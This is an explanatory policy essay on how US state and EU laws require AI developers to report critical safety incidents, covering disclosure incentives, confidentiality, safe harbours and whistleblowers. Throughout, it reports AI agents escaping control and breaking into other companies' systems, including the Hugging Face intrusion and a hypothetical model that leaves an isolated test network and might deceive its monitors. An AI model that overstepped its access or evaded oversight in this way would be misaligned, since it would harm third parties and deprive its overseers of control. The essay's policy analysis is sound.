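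A later announcement more clearly concerned a dangerous capability and not a model failure, because the models had done what researchers asked. On Saturday 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said jointly that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first and withheld the methods. The first trading day after the announcement, 7 December, may show how investors value such news, although the rumours had already moved the price.

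### Government action as a penalty

Governments and investors may react in opposite ways to evidence of capability. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict who may receive a technology, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the episode as part of what is now, in practice, a licensing system.

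A 19-day withdrawal can be expensive. Suppose the two models brought in 40% of a developer's sales, and half of those sales could not move to its older models. The developer would lose about 1% of its annual sales directly, and more if customers decided they could no longer depend on it. In percentage terms, that is larger than the average fall in share prices after a data breach.

Officials may have been reacting to Anthropic's openness, since the company had published more than most about what its models could do. If so, the withdrawal was a disclosure penalty in the strict sense. But it is at least as consistent with the known facts that officials were worried about the abilities of the strongest models in general. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month also sought government access to the strongest models before release,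 which would let officials learn what a model can do even if its developer published nothing.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon also makes the role of disclosure harder to judge. The administration had been in open conflict with the company since February, and may have been more willing to use force against it than against a more cooperative developer. Disclosure may still have played a role, but a developer that cited the withdrawal as a reason to keep quiet would be assuming that the government would not have found out otherwise.

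The penalties for Grok and OpenAI were different in kind. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok while it was harming people in public, and California sued OpenAI over an intrusion with a known victim. In both cases officials responded to harm that had already happened, and could have done so whether or not the developer had reported it first.

### What the developers changed

OpenAI changed its release process after the flattery episode, saying it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to stop a release, even if tests with users looked good. In August 2026, the month after it admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face intrusion, it slowed its model development, which is more expensive than revising a policy. The timing suggests a connection, though the company was also under pressure from employees and officials.

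Around the time of its November announcement, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to work on alignment, security and monitoring, according to Nolan, and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Amodei also proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, but Anthropic agreed to try only a 14-day wait.

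A fall in the share price probably did not cause these changes, because Anthropic had been listed for less than two weeks and transferring that many people takes time to plan. Criticism from former allies is a more plausible cause. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company's split with the AI safety movement that had helped to create it. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters, and one speaker was a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic over safety. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

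These critics could not impose a financial penalty directly, but they could make it harder for Anthropic to hire and keep researchers who care about safety. That may matter more to a developer than a few days of falling share prices, since its models depend on fairly few specialists. This pressure is also a reason to doubt how long the changes will last, since a company can announce a transfer of staff in November and reverse it in March with much less publicity. The first commitment that outsiders can easily check is the start of training in January, which Amodei promised to postpone again if the safety work was not ready.

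## Incident-reporting duties for AI developers

California already had a law requiring AI developers to report their most serious failures when OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The state said the intrusion did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). New York and the European Union have also passed laws with reporting duties. All of these laws leave out many of the failures developers have had, and the reports go to officials rather than to customers or shareholders.

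### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It followed *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which proposed an approach called "trust but verify": developers design their own safety practices and disclose evidence about them, and the government checks. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

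1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

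A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, even if an intrusion reduced another company's market value by $2 billion.

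New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, which the legislature did in March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) notes that the two laws now share some key definitions but set different reporting deadlines. Illinois has also passed a law covering incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

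The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, including five days for a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but it must still comply with the Act.

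| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations | Similar, if developed, deployed or operating in New York | General-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
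| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Does the developer have to publish the report? | No | No | No |

New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can fall before or after California's 15-day deadline because the two periods start at different points. California's period starts when the developer discovers the incident. According to Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), New York's starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred. If Tarnfield discovers an incident on 1 March 2027, its California deadline is 16 March, however long it takes to classify the incident. Its New York deadline is 13 March if it decides on 10 March that the incident qualifies, or 2 April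 if it decides on 30 March.

California's duty also has some odd gaps. It applies to every frontier developer, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue can be fined under the law for hiding a critical incident. Even large developers have to report only incidents involving models above the computing threshold, so better training methods could produce a very capable model that the duty doesn't cover. The state's technology department must recommend by January 2027 whether to change these definitions.

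If Tarnfield has annual sales of $20 billion, the EU could fine it up to $600 million and California up to $1 million per violation. Suppose reporting an incident would cost Tarnfield $2 million in legal work and official scrutiny, and being exposed for not reporting it would cost the same $2 million plus the maximum fine. Reporting would be cheaper only if the chance of exposure was above two-thirds under California's law, or above about one in 300 with the EU's $600 million fine. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, so the real thresholds are higher.

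### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked developers for early access to their strongest models but did not require it. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, 2026).

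Federal law could override the states' reporting duties. In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot override them. Congress can, and by its own terms, SB 53 would give way to a conflicting federal law. California's emergency office can also let developers comply by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule, even if that rule does not require a report to California. New York's new office can approve federal alternatives too, according to Davis Polk. A federal system of confidential reports could therefore leave the states with less information than they would get under their own laws.

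Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for much more than a duty to report. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that in June he called for compulsory testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the training delay, proposes five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the pace of development. According to Ortutay, government agencies or organisations they license would carry out the tests, and the government could block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

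None of the five principles is specifically about reporting incidents, but embedded evaluators could make it much more reliable, because they would see failures that the developer might prefer to overlook. In the same essay, Amodei praises the White House for setting up an incident-reporting hotline with China, which would inform another government but not the public.

### One intrusion under every law

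Suppose Tarnfield tests Osprey's hacking skills on a network that its staff believe is cut off from the internet. Osprey finds a way online, enters a small haulage company's server, reads a few files and leaves. The company spends $20,000 checking its systems. Osprey's training used enough computing power for every law to apply.

Tarnfield probably would not have to report the intrusion to California. Nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the intrusion would be reportable only if Osprey had deceived Tarnfield to escape. Escaping through a gap that the staff had overlooked is not obviously deception. Tarnfield must also send the state regular summaries, which are also confidential, of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It might include the intrusion there, but only if it thought the intrusion relevant to such an assessment.

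The state's view of the Hugging Face attack supports this reading, since that attack was much more serious. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, might well have covered the attack. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's unrequested behaviour had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law was a mistake.

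The result would probably be the same in New York as in California because the definitions are similar, though New York's new office can write rules that may settle borderline cases. The EU is the most likely to require a report, since its code covers cyberattacks involving a model. But Tarnfield could argue that reading a few files was not a serious breach, or that an unreleased model was not yet on the EU market. Neither the June order nor the September accord would require a report, though an auditor under the accord might discover the intrusion.

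The SEC's rule would probably not apply to Tarnfield even if it were listed and the news were important to its shareholders. The definition that Ostertág and Stanek quote requires a threat to the company's own systems or information, and Osprey acted through Tarnfield's systems but endangered someone else's. The haulage company, if listed, would have had an incident under that definition, but $20,000 is very unlikely to be material.

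A few changes to the facts would give quite different results.

| What happens | Report to California? | Report to the EU? | SEC incident filing by Tarnfield? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original case | Probably not | Possibly | No |
| Osprey deceives Tarnfield's monitors to escape | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Possibly | Possibly |
| The victim loses $200m but nobody is hurt | Probably not | Probably | No |
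| The victim is a hospital and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | No |
| Osprey also damages Tarnfield's own servers | Probably not | Possibly | Yes, if material |

The $200 million case is the strangest result because California's law would not require Tarnfield to report it, even though it would be one of the most expensive AI failures so far.

Tarnfield's general duties to investors could still matter where the SEC's incident rule does not. If Tarnfield's annual report warned that its models "could" enter other companies' systems when one already had, investors might sue on the grounds that the warning was misleading. The public might also learn of the incident from the victim. If Osprey had copied customers' social security numbers, state law might require the haulage company to notify them, and the company would have every reason to say whose model had copied the numbers.

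### Whether reporting helps candid developers

One of the best arguments for compulsory reporting is that voluntary disclosure can penalise honest companies. Suppose one developer discloses 12 intrusions a year and a rival discloses none. Customers may conclude that the first developer's model is more dangerous, although the rival may have had intrusions and not disclosed them. If both companies had to report intrusions, customers could compare them more fairly.

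Developers' practices were uneven before the laws. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, reported that OpenAI described formal plans for responding to safety incidents, but the institute found no information on a framework for reporting serious incidents at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind may have had one, but outsiders could not compare the two companies.

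After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company said it wanted the law amended to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI may have learned from the attack, or wanted goodwill from a state that might sue it. It also had a commercial reason to support a wider reporting duty, because the public already knew about its worst incident but might not know about its rivals'.

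However, California's law does little to make the comparison fairer. From January 2027, the emergency office must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, but with only anonymised, combined figures. Customers could learn that developers reported three incidents but not which developers reported them, so a company that discloses voluntarily would still be the only one with a public record.

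The first summary was not due until January 2027, so in early December 2026 outsiders had no official count of the reports filed under the law. Readers could easily mistake a low count for a safe year. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI alleges that the company admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those cases met the reporting threshold, the first summary could record no incidents.

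### The incentive not to look

A duty to report failures may make developers less willing to look for them. Suppose Tarnfield's model, Osprey, escapes from tests 20 times in a year, and Tarnfield detects 90% of the escapes and reports 18 incidents. A rival's model escapes 40 times, but the rival detects only 20% and reports eight. Ranked by number of reports, the rival would look safer, even though its model escaped twice as often.

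SB 53 only partly addresses this. Large developers must publish a framework that includes how they identify critical safety incidents, and the state can fine them for not following it. But according to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer is therefore less likely to break its promises if it promises very little monitoring.

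Outsiders can catch some of what developers miss. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI overlooked or ignored signs of escaped agents for weeks, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face. SB 53 also lets members of the public report incidents to the state. But outsiders are likely to notice only failures that affect someone outside the company. If a model deceives its developer's monitors but never acts outside the company's systems, only someone inside can report it.

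Embedded evaluators are a more direct answer, provided they see the raw records and not only what the developer chooses to show them. Regulators could also ask how much testing a company did and how it looked for escapes. Eighteen escapes in a million hours of well-monitored testing are much less worrying than eight in ten thousand hours with hardly any monitoring. These measures would make it easier to see which companies were looking away, though the incentive to do so would remain.

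Developers can also avoid reports by defining incidents narrowly. Tarnfield might call Osprey's intrusion a configuration error, which would be accurate but incomplete. Definitions that depend on deception, loss of control or catastrophic risk make this easy. A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters a system without its owner's permission. It would cover the haulage company's case regardless of the damage or Osprey's goal.

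The objection to a broad rule is that it would produce too many reports. Companies filed too readily in the first months of the SEC's rule, and an AI agent might make thousands of attempts at unauthorized access in an afternoon. California would have to sort trivial cases from serious ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, treats this sorting as one of the choices that will shape the state's approach for years. It also urges California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Requiring a short form for minor cases and a full report for serious ones would keep the work manageable. California's form is already short: the date, a plain description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

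California may widen its rules. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans after the summer's incidents, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An agency plan cannot change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so only the legislature could broaden the law's reporting duty.

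### Confidential and public reports

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The legislature reasoned that releasing a report might threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This is sensible when a security flaw has not been fixed, since a detailed account of how Osprey escaped would help anyone who wanted to repeat the escape. Confidentiality also removes the fear of a share-price reaction, so a developer might report an incident even if the fine for not reporting were small.

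A confidential report puts no market pressure on the developer, because customers and investors do not see it. A bank choosing between Osprey and a rival model cannot compare their incident records, and researchers cannot study how markets react to the incidents. Managers of a listed developer would also know something important that their shareholders did not.

SB 53 also does not mention sharing reports with other developers that might have the same flaw, though it allows officials to pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that safety-critical information should reach government, industry and civil society. These audiences do not need the same details, so officials could receive the full record, other developers the technical cause, and the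 public a short statement of what happened and to whom.

Removing names from reports is a common compromise. In US aviation, pilots and others send confidential reports of safety problems to a system run by NASA, which removes identifying details and makes many of the reports public. This works partly because there are so many pilots. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a report that hundreds of agents had attacked a platform for sharing models would not stay anonymous for long. Delaying publication would probably work better. A law could keep a report confidential for 90 days while the developer repaired the flaw, then publish it under the company's name, much as researchers do with software vulnerabilities. If further training had only made the failure rarer, the regulator could publish what happened and keep the method secret.

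### Safe harbours and whistleblowers

Developers may still fear that a confidential report will become evidence against them, and SB 53 does little to ease that fear. The attorney general, who enforces the law, can handle incident reports, and the act does not prevent lawsuits under other laws. California's case against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. After reading that complaint, a lawyer might well advise a client to report only what the statute clearly requires.

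The complaint also suggests how little a developer may disclose without a clear duty to report. It alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the attorney general accuses the company of stonewalling. These are one side's allegations, but a company facing a lawsuit has strong reasons to say little, and the state might have learned more from a routine report filed months earlier.

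A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from a penalty if they meet certain conditions. US pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. An AI law could similarly waive fines for developers that report promptly, preserve their records and help repair the damage.

Such a rule can encourage reporting as effectively as a much larger fine. In the earlier example, reporting cost Tarnfield $2 million and exposure cost $3 million, including California's $1 million fine, so reporting was worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was above two-thirds. If a safe harbour cut the cost of reporting to $1 million, that threshold would fall to one-third. To achieve the same result through the fine alone, California would have to raise it to $4 million.

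A safe harbour could let a careless developer escape punishment by reporting its own failures. The safe harbour can avoid most of this problem by covering only the regulator's fines, so that victims could still sue for the damage. It could also exclude repeated or deliberate failures. Developers would still have some fear of reporting, which is probably unavoidable if they are also to have a reason to prevent incidents.

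New York has taken a small step in this direction. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) describes the governor's attempt to soften liability by letting a developer explain which parts of an incident it controlled and which someone else controlled. This helps when a customer has modified the model, but it would not help Tarnfield, whose own staff set up the test. According to IRMI, a publisher of risk and insurance guidance, individuals cannot sue under the act, so enforcement depends on public officials.

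Whistleblowers make it riskier for developers to hide failures, because they may expose ones that no outsider could detect. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people in the company about a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, for example, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

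The section's protections are strong but cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed Osprey's intrusion while repairing a server might not qualify. Other employees have California's general protection for reporting violations of the law, but that may not help if keeping the intrusion secret was legal. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards.

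The act's special protections do not cover people who go to the press. In November, employees told Axios that unreleased models were too dangerous, and their warning reached customers and investors within hours. If they had gone to the attorney general instead, those in jobs the act covers might have had legal protection, but their reports would have been exempt from the public records law.
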